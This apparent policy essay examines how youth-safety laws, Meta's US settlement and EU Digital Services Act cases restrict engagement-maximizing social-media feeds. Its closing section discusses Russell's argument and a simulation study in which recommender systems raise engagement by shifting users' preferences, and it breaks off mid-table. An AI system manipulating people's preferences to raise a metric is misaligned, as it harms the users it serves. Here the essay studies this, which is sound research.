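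The clause could also burden competitors. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) note in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the deal could help Meta by drawing rivals into the same rules while leaving its core recommendation business largely intact. Meta had already introduced teen accounts in 2024, and it helped write the terms, so it can probably meet them more easily than a company that had no say in them. A service with a younger audience would also lose more from the same limits.

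The payments would also burden some companies more than others. A payment of $5.3 billion is about 13% of YouTube's 2025 advertising revenue, while Meta's full $18 billion is about 9% of its 2025 revenue. YouTube's owner, Alphabet, could easily afford the $5.3 billion. Snap, with 2025 revenue of $5.9 billion, could not afford a similar payment.

Judging by Meta's figures, the contingent payment seems a poor bargain if the company only wants to protect its revenue from teenagers. Spread over ten years, $5.3 billion is $530 million a year, more than a quarter of the most Meta says it earns from them. For the payment to be worthwhile, binding the rivals would have to save Meta at least that much, even though Meta's own limits would tighten at the same time.

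Meta could plausibly have accepted the clause anyway for three reasons. Teenagers may be worth far more to it as future adults than they bring in now. It may see a benefit in the cost to its competitors. Or it may expect the rivals never to meet the conditions, in which case the clause added $5 billion to the states' headline figure at little expected cost to Meta. More than one of these reasons could apply, and the published terms don't show how much each one mattered.

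The conditions are better evidence of the clause's purpose than Meta's open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to join it. Requiring a one-hour limit and a night block on every major app addresses the problem of teenagers switching to less restricted apps, and Meta would have to follow the same rules. But teenagers don't choose an app by how much its owner has paid the states, so requiring YouTube and TikTok to pay billions of dollars would do nothing about switching. The payments might compensate the public for past harm, but their main competitive effect would be to leave Meta's rivals with less money. Common limits would have been enough if the only aim had been to keep Meta from losing teenagers to apps without them.

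## Youth-safety laws: what they restrict and what happened to use

Meta's settlement offers the states extra money if its rivals accept similar limits, but a law can bind every platform at once. Legislators have restricted who may have an account, how long or at what hours minors may use a service, and how a service may rank a minor's feed. Only the ranking rules directly restrict engagement maximization. Age limits remove some users but leave the feed unchanged for everyone else, and time limits stop the feed after an hour or two without changing what it shows until then.

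### Australia's minimum age

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, considers ten popular platforms covered, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. The law restricts only accounts, so a 12-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in.

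Within weeks, platforms had cut off about 4.7 million accounts in Australia, which has 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, according to Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance law prompts removal of 4.7M underage accounts*. That is nearly two accounts per child, so the total is a poor measure of how many children left. As Millennium Post's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban* points out, many people have several accounts, and the regulator did not report how many new ones children had opened.

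eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. The table shows the percentage who had an account they had used in the past four weeks, and the percentage who had used the platform at all, with or without an account.

| Platform | Account, before | Account, after | Any use, before | Any use, after |
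|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten | 52.4 | 42.1 | 85.9 | 81.5 |
| YouTube | 33.2 | 23.3 | 78.0 | 73.6 |
| Snapchat | 28.6 | 23.3 | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| TikTok | 28.2 | 21.7 | 35.8 | 34.6 |
| Instagram | 21.6 | 19.3 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Facebook | 12.4 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 17.2 |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. If Australia has about 1.9 million children aged 10 to 15, roughly 190,000 fewer had an account. About three in five children said they used social media at least daily, the same as before. The survey had no comparison group outside Australia. The children were also a few months older when surveyed again, which would normally increase their use, so the law's effect may be slightly larger than these figures suggest.

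About 13% of the children had an account before the law but not afterwards, and most of them kept using a restricted platform without one. Companies have less information to personalize feeds for people who aren't logged in, so an age limit may indirectly weaken personalization. The limit also removes the parental controls attached to an account, as YouTube argued before the law took effect.

Most children who kept an account could do so without a sophisticated workaround. Half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location. Some platforms also let children repeat a check until they passed, according to Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety*.

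The government has since raised the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$109.2 million (about US$75 million). In 2025 Meta took in that much about every three and a quarter hours. In October 2026 the communications minister said she expected the regulator to take Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to court, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. Court challenges to the age limit are due to be heard in November, EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports.

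Critics had warned that children would move to less regulated apps. In March the regulator said it had seen no significant migration, probably because children's friends were not on the smaller services, according to Biometric Update's *Australian government not posturing with SMMA enforcement efforts*. The later survey found that the share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 41% to 52%, and the share using Pinterest rose from 17% to 22%. But the children reported using social media as often as before, so the extra messaging did not simply replace time on feeds. eSafety cautions that the changes between platforms may be ordinary fluctuation.

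The law may have done more to reduce the pressure to use these apps because others do. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. However, among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23% to 33%. Some parents may therefore think their children are using social media less because the children are hiding it.

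Other governments also moved toward age limits. In November 2025, Denmark's government agreed with other parties on a minimum age of 15, and France's National Assembly voted for the same age in January 2026. Malaysia announced a limit of 16 in late 2025, and Spain's prime minister proposed the same limit in February 2026.

### Time limits in China and Virginia

China comes closest to restricting all the competing apps at once. It blocks YouTube, Instagram and Facebook, so a teenager who reaches a limit on one Chinese app can't easily turn to an unrestricted foreign one. In 2021 regulators limited minors to an hour a day of online games, only on Fridays, weekends and holidays. The same year Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, limited users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and shut them out overnight. A 2023 government draft proposed a "minor mode" for phones and apps, with daily limits of 40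 minutes for children under 8, one hour for those under 16 and two hours for older teenagers.

China also regulates ranking. Rules in force since March 2022 require companies to let users of any age switch off personalized recommendations, and forbid algorithms that lead minors into addiction. Outsiders can easily check whether an app lets users switch off recommendations, but the ban on addictive algorithms is much vaguer, because an inspector would have to decide when an effective feed becomes addictive.

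The best figures on use are for games. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of playing time on its domestic games in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. Their share of spending fell from 4.8% to 1.1%. The earlier 2019 rules, which allowed minors 90 minutes on most days, seem to have had less effect. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after those rules took effect and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell.

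These findings can both be right, because the 2021 rules were much stricter. But Tencent can count only the players it identifies as minors, so it counts a child using a grandparent's account as an adult. Zendle and colleagues' data covered players of all ages, so a change among minors could have been hard to see. Neither source covers short video. ByteDance, which owns Douyin, still earns most of its revenue in China, so limits on children have not prevented it from building a very large business there.

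A Virginia law that took effect in January 2026 limited users under 16 to one hour a day on each app, though parents could raise or lower the limit. A teenager with three apps could still spend three hours a day on feeds, but in Ichihashi and Kim's model, a separate cap on each platform is the better design. There is little evidence from Virginia on whether this is true in practice. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued on free-speech grounds, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the law in February 2026.

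### California's and New York's rules on feeds

California's SB 976, adopted in 2024, restricts the feed itself. Under the definition in Judge Edward Davila's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a feed is addictive if the service relies even partly on data about a user or her device to choose or order other people's posts for her. The law exempts private messages, some search results and posts from creators she has explicitly asked to see, so a chronological feed of accounts she follows is allowed.

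This definition depends on personalization, not engagement. Without parental permission, a platform could apparently show every teenager in California the posts with the most comments nationwide, a crude form of engagement ranking. But it might need that permission to rank posts by the subjects each teenager said she wanted to see. The rule restricts the most effective form of engagement maximization, but also some of the alternatives.

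A platform that knows a user is under 18 must get a parent's verifiable consent before showing that user an addictive feed. It must also let parents limit the user's daily time on the feed, with the limit set to one hour by default. From January 1, 2027, platforms will have to assess whether users are minors, under the state attorney general's regulations.

NetChoice first challenged the whole law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of it standing in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson. *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025), by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported California in court, describes the result. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately over the feed rules. Judge Davila refused to block the rules on August 5, 2026, and later that month refused to suspend them during the appeal,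 according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The companies took their request to the appeals court.

| SB 976 provision | Outcome of these rulings |
|---|---|
| Parental consent for a personalized feed | Not blocked |
| One-hour default limit on that feed | Not blocked |
| Parental option of a non-personalized feed | Not blocked |
| Private accounts by default | Not blocked |
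| Default block on use and notifications at certain hours | Blocked |
| Like counts hidden by default | Blocked |
| Compulsory public disclosures | Blocked |

Rules on engagement ranking have thus done better in court than the block on certain hours, even though ranking looks more like publishing. The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated some moderation of posts as protected expression. They argued that a personalized feed also has a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Judge Davila called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests." He contrasted a decision to ban posts about self-harm, which expresses a value, with a prediction that someone will watch a cat video (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

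Calling a ranking score a mirror of what people want is generous, because the company chooses the weights. The companies made a similar point when they told Davila that their employees had chosen to maximize engagement, but he was not persuaded that this choice expressed anything. His answer is reasonable if the question is whether the company has an opinion about the posts, but the company still chose what the feed would favor. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the feed mainly reflects the user's impulsive self.

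By Davila's account, the appeals court placed feeds on a spectrum, from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' revealed preferences. A company that ranks purely by predicted engagement would have the weakest free-speech defense, and its defense would improve the more it ranked by its own view of quality.

Teenagers have a free-speech claim of their own. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups, which argues that the state may not make teenagers get permission before seeing recommended posts from other users. If her parents refused, a 17-year-old would lose a useful way to find people who share an unusual hobby or an illness. Defenders of the law can reply that she could still search and follow accounts, but those options help less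 when she doesn't yet know whom to follow.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, defines an addictive feed in nearly the same words. It also requires parental consent before platforms can show minors such a feed or send them notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. These restrictions begin 180 days after the state attorney general completes her regulations. She was still taking comments on a draft on December 1, 2025, so the restrictions could not have begun before the end of May 2026. The draft rules would apply only where users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds, which would exclude many sites with a small recommendation panel.

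### The Kids Online Safety Act

A federal law could replace this patchwork, but Congress has not passed one. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to let minors switch off personalized recommendations and to take reasonable care that their design features do not contribute to harms such as compulsive use. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. In December 2025, a House version dropped the reasonable-care requirement.

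The industry was divided over the bill. Snap, X and Microsoft endorsed it, while NetChoice opposed it as a threat to free speech. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, but that covers all subjects, not just this bill. Meta has also supported laws that make app stores check users' ages, which would shift much of that work to Apple and Google.

A general duty of care would face legal trouble even if Congress passed it. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) discusses another California law, which required companies to consider children's "best interests" and avoid "material detriment" to them. The appeals court found both terms too vague, partly because it was unclear whether lost sleep or hurt feelings counted. Johnson, who works for a group that supports these laws, is still optimistic about more precise ones. Companies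 would find it easier to follow a rule about which data may shape a feed than an order not to harm children, but they could follow such a rule while the harm continued.

### Evidence of harm and the price of age checks

Many researchers doubt that social media does enough harm to justify such laws. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use their phones more.

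The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) helped inspire age limits, replies that averages over all screen use hide larger effects on heavy users and girls. He also argues that the damage is partly collective and would not fully show up in comparisons between individual users, because a teenager without an account still lives among friends who are always online.

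Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used Facebook's gradual expansion across American colleges, which began in 2004, to estimate its effect on students' mental health. They found that mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook reached a college. This is some of the best evidence that social media can cause harm, but it is poor evidence against engagement ranking. Facebook did not yet rank its feed by engagement, and the students seem to have suffered mainly from comparing themselves with others, which students can also do with a chronological feed.

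Most children in Australia's survey reported little or no change in their well-being, but most were also still using the platforms, so the survey can't yet settle the dispute. Supporters of feed rules can argue that waiting for conclusive evidence carries its own risks, and that California lets parents restore the feed. That is a fair defense of a default setting, but it supports an outright age limit less well because parents can't waive one.

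Age checks burden adults too, because a platform has to establish who is an adult in order to exempt them. In 2025 hackers obtained images of about 70,000 Discord users' identity documents, which people had supplied for age-related appeals. To limit this risk, Australia's law forbids platforms from making government identification the only option. Estimating age from a face avoids collecting documents, but errors are more common near the legal threshold of 16, where accuracy matters most. Australia's platforms kept many checks light, and the survey shows that light checks achieve little.

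### What the laws cost, and whom they favor

So far, the large platforms have lost few users to these laws, and probably little revenue. The fall in accounts among Australian children is too small to notice among Meta's roughly 3.5 billion daily users. California's feed rules could affect users who bring in more revenue, but the immediate losses would still be modest. Meta says teenagers bring in less than $2 billion a year. If Californians account for a tenth of that, and losing the personalized feed cuts their use by 10%, as the chronological feed did on Instagram in 2020, Meta would lose about $20 million a year. It takes in that much within an hour. If use fell by a third, which is closer to the effect of removing Reels, the loss would be about $67 million a year.

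Yet Meta told the appeals court that without quick relief it would "have to fundamentally transform its services," according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). Companies asking for an injunction have a reason to exaggerate, and Davila had already found that compliance would not cause them irreparable harm. But in the same week of August 2026, Meta accepted a two-hour daily limit for teenagers in its settlement with the states and fought a rule that would take away the personalized feed in one of them, California. It may care more about keeping the recommender system than about teenagers' use beyond two hours a day. It may also fear that a court victory for California would encourage similar rules for adults.

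Meta, Google and TikTok are all fighting California's rule, even though it binds all three. If absorbing feeds mainly moved time between apps, the platforms should welcome a rule that restrains them all. Their opposition suggests that they expect to lose time to sleep, games and conversation as well as to each other, or that the principle worries them more than the lost time.

A rule restricting personalized feeds for teenagers would favor Meta over TikTok, the rival that forced it to build Reels. Without a personalized feed, a teenager on Instagram would still have her friends' posts and stories. TikTok's users spend almost no time on friends' videos, so TikTok would have much less left to offer.

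Youth-safety laws both help and hurt small companies. Australia's regulator has concentrated on five large platforms, which gives smaller ones lighter scrutiny for now, and Pinterest and Reddit gained young users in the survey. But checking ages costs a small company more per user. The regulator also says it will watch for large numbers of children moving to other services, so a new app that became popular with them could draw scrutiny. TikTok's early growth in America came partly from Musical.ly's teenage users, and an effective age limit would make it harder for the next competitor to start that way.

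## The Digital Services Act: proceedings against recommender design

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess what harm their design could do, to adults as well as children, and to reduce it. Unlike California's law, it does not define which feeds a platform may not show a teenager without a parent's consent. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, judges whether the platforms have done enough. It has told TikTok and Meta to change how they rank everyone's default feed, a change that Meta's American settlement did not require, but it has not yet forced either company to do so.

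### What the law requires of a feed

The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, Snapchat and Pinterest all qualify. Five articles of the law affect ranking:

- **Article 27:** a platform must explain the main parameters of its recommender system in its terms, including which criteria matter most and why. If it offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily.
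- **Article 28:** a platform open to minors must take appropriate measures to protect their privacy, safety and security.
- **Article 34:** a very large platform must assess the systemic risks of its service every year, including risks to mental well-being, and consider how its recommender system influences them. It must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.
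- **Article 35:** it must then reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the recommender system.
- **Article 38:** it must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use a profile of the user.

Articles 27 and 38 are the easiest to check and probably also the easiest to obey. A company can disclose that it ranks videos by predicted watch time, add a second feed, and keep ranking the original feed the same way. Articles 34 and 35 could restrict engagement maximization, but they don't mention infinite scroll or define how much engagement is too much.

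Lawyers therefore disagree about how far these articles reach. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the case against Meta "contestable" and argues that strategic and symbolic purposes explain the case better. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) places the similar case against TikTok squarely within the law's systemic-risk framework. It cites recital 67, part of the law's preamble, which warns against manipulating users' choices. Recital 83 more specifically lists interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions" as a source of risk. Recitals guide a court's interpretation but create no duties, so the Commission still has to prove its case under the articles.

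### From opening a case to an appeal

The Commission first opens formal proceedings, during which it can demand internal documents and data. If it suspects a breach, it issues a preliminary finding. The company may then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators.

The Commission can end a case by accepting binding commitments from the company. Otherwise it may issue a non-compliance decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. The company can appeal to the EU's General Court, and then to the Court of Justice on points of law.

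The law sets no deadline for finishing a case. The first case to end in a fine, against X, took almost two years. The Commission opened it in December 2023, issued a preliminary finding in July 2024 and fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025. The fine was for selling blue checkmarks that misled users about who had been verified, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these offenses concerned engagement ranking, but in January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation of X to cover its new recommender system.

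If the case against Meta also takes 17 months from preliminary finding to decision, the decision will come in December 2027, and an appeal could add years.

### TikTok Lite

The Commission's quickest success against a feature designed to raise engagement involved the reward program in TikTok Lite, an app TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. The program gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for gift vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings on April 22 because TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch, and threatened to suspend the program.

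TikTok suspended the program two days later. In August the Commission legally bound the company to its promise to withdraw the program from the EU and not replace it with anything similar. The case took 105 days.

TikTok gave up very little. The program had run for a few weeks in two countries, and the main app's feed stayed the same. But the Commission has continued to object to such rewards. In early 2026 it opened proceedings against the shopping platform Shein, partly over the points it gives for user activity, as Isola notes in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*.

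### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

The next two cases concerned the companies' main products. The European Commission set out its objections in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

| | TikTok, February 6, 2026 | Facebook and Instagram, July 10, 2026 |
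|---|---|---|
| Features named | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, highly personalized recommender system | The same four |
| Evidence overlooked, according to the Commission | Minors' use at night; how often users open the app | Minors' use at night; how optimizing formats such as Reels could cause compulsive use |
| Faults in existing safeguards | Time limits are easy to dismiss; parental controls take time and skill | The same, including the time limits that teenagers have by default |
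| Changes suggested | Disable infinite scroll "over time"; add effective breaks, including at night; adapt the recommender system | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; add effective breaks; make the recommender system "less engagement-oriented" |

These changes would cost Meta more than the settlement it signed with the American states less than seven weeks after the July finding. The Commission has not suggested a daily limit like the one the settlement sets for teenagers, but its changes would apply to adults, who bring in nearly all of Meta's revenue.

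The demand for a less engagement-oriented recommender system is the most important and the vaguest. A company could slightly reduce the weight it gives comments and claim to have met the demand. Li and Gao's simulation of X suggested that even larger changes to the weights may achieve little, so the Commission would need to check what users see and how long they stay.

The other demands depend on a particular theory of addiction. Mbioh (2026), in *Social media addiction and the Digital Services Act*, argues that the law takes a largely mechanical view, in which specific interface features trigger harmful behavior. If that view is too simple, turning off autoplay may do little for someone who opens the app because she is lonely.

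TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge it by every available means, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that Meta also disputes the allegations against it.

According to a post on Verfassungsblog (2026), an EU spokesperson said that 13- to 18-year-olds use TikTok far more than any other platform after midnight. The Commission's claim could be important evidence on the economics as well as on health. Platforms have less to gain from a common rule if the extra minutes users spend on them come out of sleep.

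### Viewing time and the For You feed

On November 6, 2026, the Commission made another preliminary finding, that TikTok's ranking of videos in the For You feed leads people into "rabbit holes", where watching videos about sadness or body image brings more of the same. An unnamed official said this was the first time the Commission had directly examined the engagement-based recommendation model, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Hungarian report drawing on Politico. An official also acknowledged that the target was TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

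TikTok already tries to break up runs of similar videos and has a "not interested" button. The Commission considers neither effective, partly because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* lists the changes the Commission suggests: relying more on explicit preferences, no longer using viewing time as a signal, making the controls easier to find and testing the algorithm regularly.

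Dropping viewing time could mean two different things. The first is to remove it from the ranking score. TikTok's 2021 formula included a term for expected playing time, and without that term a video could score only through predicted likes, comments and plays. In the invented example of the cat clip, the parking quarrel and the documentary, the time-heavy weights put the documentary first with 1.31. Without viewing time, the scores are:

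- cat clip: 0.31
- parking quarrel: 0.13
- documentary: 0.11

The documentary falls from first to last because people watch it for a long time but rarely react to it. The feed still ranks by engagement, and the quarrel stays on top under the comment-heavy weights. A company could therefore comply and still maximize likes and comments, perhaps with worse results for users.

The second meaning is to stop using viewing time to infer what a person likes, which would be a much greater change. TikTok's users don't react to most of the videos they see, so viewing time is often the best clue to what interests them. Without it, the feed would adapt to users more slowly, and they might well spend less time on it. The change would serve the Commission's purpose, since a user who lingers over videos about self-harm has not asked for more of them, but it would remove much of what makes TikTok distinctive.

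In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok accepts that repeated exposure to permitted videos may harm well-being, and it rates the risk from "online engagement" as medium after its safeguards. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok supports this rating with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules. But the rabbit-hole problem concerns videos that don't break the rules, so a person could see five permitted videos about weight loss in a row without affecting those figures. TikTok also doesn't state in the assessment how much repetition it allows.

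Isola's criticism of the risk assessment is convincing, but a poor assessment doesn't prove that the feed causes harm. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, reports that two Amnesty International studies documented how children who engage with videos about mental health can end up with a feed full of depressive content. The studies show how the feed responds, but measuring the effect on the children's health would require comparing them with similar children who saw a more varied feed.

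TikTok also rejected the November finding. According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, the company told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users already have direct control over what they see.

### The feed that almost nobody chooses

Article 38 already lets Europeans turn off personalized ranking. An EU official said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users do so, according to Világgazdaság. That would be about 356,000 of its 178 million users in the EU. A chronological feed reduced the time users spent on Facebook by a fifth in 2020. If it had the same effect on these TikTok users, TikTok would lose about 0.04% of its viewing time in the EU.

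The figure is a strong sign that optional feeds do not threaten the business, but weaker evidence that users like being profiled. Most people leave default settings alone, and many may not know that this one exists. TikTok's alternative is also unappealing to people who follow few accounts, because a feed of generally popular videos has little to do with their interests.

A non-profiled feed can also be hard to keep. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, complained to an Amsterdam court that Meta made its non-profiled feeds difficult to find and switched people back to the ranked feed. In October 2025, four weeks before a general election, the court ordered Meta to give users in the Netherlands an easily accessible choice of feed and to remember that choice when they moved around the app or reopened it. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

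Meta objected that the Commission should decide such questions instead of national courts, and said it would appeal. The maximum penalty equals about 15 minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue. The order to remember the user's choice matters more than the penalty, because people who have to change the setting at every visit will soon give up. However, the ranked feed could remain the default, so most Dutch users would still see it unless they changed the setting.

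### The largest possible fine and the amount imposed

The Digital Services Act caps fines at 6% of a company's turnover in the previous year. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, so its ceiling for a decision made in 2026 is about $12.1 billion, almost exactly the same as the guaranteed part of its settlement with the American states. If its revenue grows by 25% in 2026, the ceiling for a decision made in 2027 will be about $15 billion. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make its ceiling about $11.2 billion.

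So far the Commission has imposed no penalty for recommender design. The TikTok Lite case ended without a fine, and the others remain at the preliminary stage. Világgazdaság notes that the November accusation was the fifth against TikTok under the DSA and that none has yet led to a fine.

Meta accepted binding commitments on content moderation on November 30, 2026. It must let users report illegal content within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and explain how they can appeal when it removes their posts. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the company has four months to make the changes. The commitments do not change the ranking score, and the investigations of addictive design and rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram were still open.

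A maximum fine would be a serious punishment. If engagement ranking added 5% to Meta's revenue everywhere and the EU provided a fifth of that revenue (both figures are illustrative), ranking European feeds by engagement would earn Meta an extra 1% of its worldwide turnover a year. A maximum fine would equal six years of that gain. Daily penalties at the maximum rate would cost Meta five times the gain for as long as it refused to comply, or about $27.5 million a day at its 2025 revenue.

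The deterrent is much weaker if companies expect the Commission to fine them far less than the maximum. A fine as large as X's would be about 1% of the maximum for Meta. The Commission must also keep the fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, so the full 6% is unlikely for a first offense under an untested interpretation of the law.

### Pressure from Washington

American politicians have made enforcement riskier for the EU. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine on X an attack on American technology companies and the American people. Later in December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies, including Spotify and SAP, with fees and restrictions. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four European campaigners from entering the United States.

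The American objections that the law censors speech and singles out American companies do not apply well to the cases on addictive design. Autoplay conveys no opinion, and the Commission made nearly the same demands of Chinese-owned TikTok five months before it made them of Meta. The free-speech objection is more plausible when applied to changes in ranking, and Meta, Google and TikTok have made a version of it in California.

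The Commission issued its preliminary finding against Meta in July 2026 despite the pressure. But a preliminary finding imposes no fine, so it is weak evidence that the Commission would risk American retaliation. A large fine on Meta would be much stronger evidence.

### One rule for every large platform

The DSA's duties apply to all very large platforms, so none of them should have to risk losing users by acting alone. Isola expects the TikTok finding to have implications for other platforms with similar feeds, since they too must assess whether their recommender systems lead users from one video to a harmful sequence. Dittmer argues that the leading platforms share the same harmful design and that the EU should replace piecemeal fixes with clear binding rules.

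The companies have the same duties under the Act, but the Commission enforces it one company at a time, and a company can wait for its own case before changing anything. If TikTok had to stop using viewing time in 2027 while the investigation of Meta's rabbit holes continued, Instagram could go on using it for Reels. TikTok would then be at a competitive disadvantage, even though the law binds both companies. YouTube, where users spent more time when Meta's feeds became less absorbing in the 2020 experiment, is not a defendant in any of these design cases.

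The Commission could reduce this problem by deciding the cases against TikTok and Meta together, with the same deadline for both. A more specific law would go further. Isola writes that the planned Digital Fairness Act, an EU consumer law, may require companies to give people effective controls to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll. But if those features stay on by default, few people will probably use the controls, since only 0.2% use TikTok's non-personalized feed. Turning the features off by default on every platform would affect far more users and would not put the first company to comply at a disadvantage.

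Even a rule for all the platforms would apply only in the EU, so each company could keep its existing feed elsewhere, just as TikTok withdrew its reward program only in the EU. A regional change would still provide evidence that experiments on individual users can't. If everyone in the EU had a less absorbing feed for several years, researchers could see whether creators changed their videos and whether users left, and compare the results with countries that kept the old ranking.

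## How far recommender systems resemble other maximizing AI

The history of these platforms may also hold lessons for companies that build other kinds of AI. A maximizing AI is a system that pushes a measured objective as high as it can, with no level at which it stops. Some people see recommender systems as the nearest thing to one that companies have deployed at scale. Their argument has four premises:

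1. A recommender system pursues a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.
2. It reaches billions of people and has side effects that the proxy does not count.
3. Competition discourages any one company from holding back.
4. More capable AI agents with open-ended objectives, such as "increase revenue", would share these traits.

If all four are true, the fate of the platforms is evidence about what would happen to companies that deploy such agents.

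The platforms' record supports the first three premises. Ranking scores leave out whatever companies cannot count. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of ads showing earwax or toenail fungus. If 0.1% of people click out of morbid curiosity, the system records a success, but it has no data on the people who left the page in disgust. Meta's expensive effort to copy TikTok is good evidence for the third premise. The fourth is harder to test because it depends on why recommender systems cause harm.

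### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage that Murray quotes in *Algorithms That Change Us*, he writes that the algorithms that select content "aren't particularly intelligent" but can affect the whole world because they influence billions of people. Russell argues that a system that maximizes clicks will change people's preferences to make them more predictable, rather than just show them what they already like, because it can then choose items they are more likely to click on. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so a system can get more clicks by making people's views more extreme. He then asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

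This passage makes the modest claim that optimizing a narrow measure can do unintended harm, which Facebook's 2018 ranking change illustrates well. Comparing the incentives of platforms and AI companies requires only this claim. The passage also makes a bolder claim, that the system learns to change people because changing them raises its score. This matters for predicting how the danger grows as systems become more capable.

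The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences to make them more predictable, as Russell describes, but doubts that any does so today. Making a user more predictable is difficult and would probably bring far less benefit than showing her what she already wants. Introducing her to a new YouTube channel may lead to many more clicks, but it gives her new information without changing what she likes. The Meta experiments of 2020 also count against the claim that current systems change preferences, since switching off ranking for three months did not measurably reduce polarization.

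### Two simulations of manipulation

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-authored, used a simulation to study the incentive he describes. It compared a myopic system, which chose items to maximize immediate engagement, with one trained through reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to maximize engagement over ten rounds.

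Each simulated user's tastes were represented by a point on a circle. Items closer to that point produced more engagement. Users' tastes drifted toward whatever they expected the system to offer them. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were in either of two regions of the circle, so a system that moved their tastes there could satisfy them more reliably.

The table shows each system's total engagement and what the same items would have been worth to users with different tastes. The last column is for a long-term system that Carroll and colleagues penalized for changing users' tastes.

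| Items valued by | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
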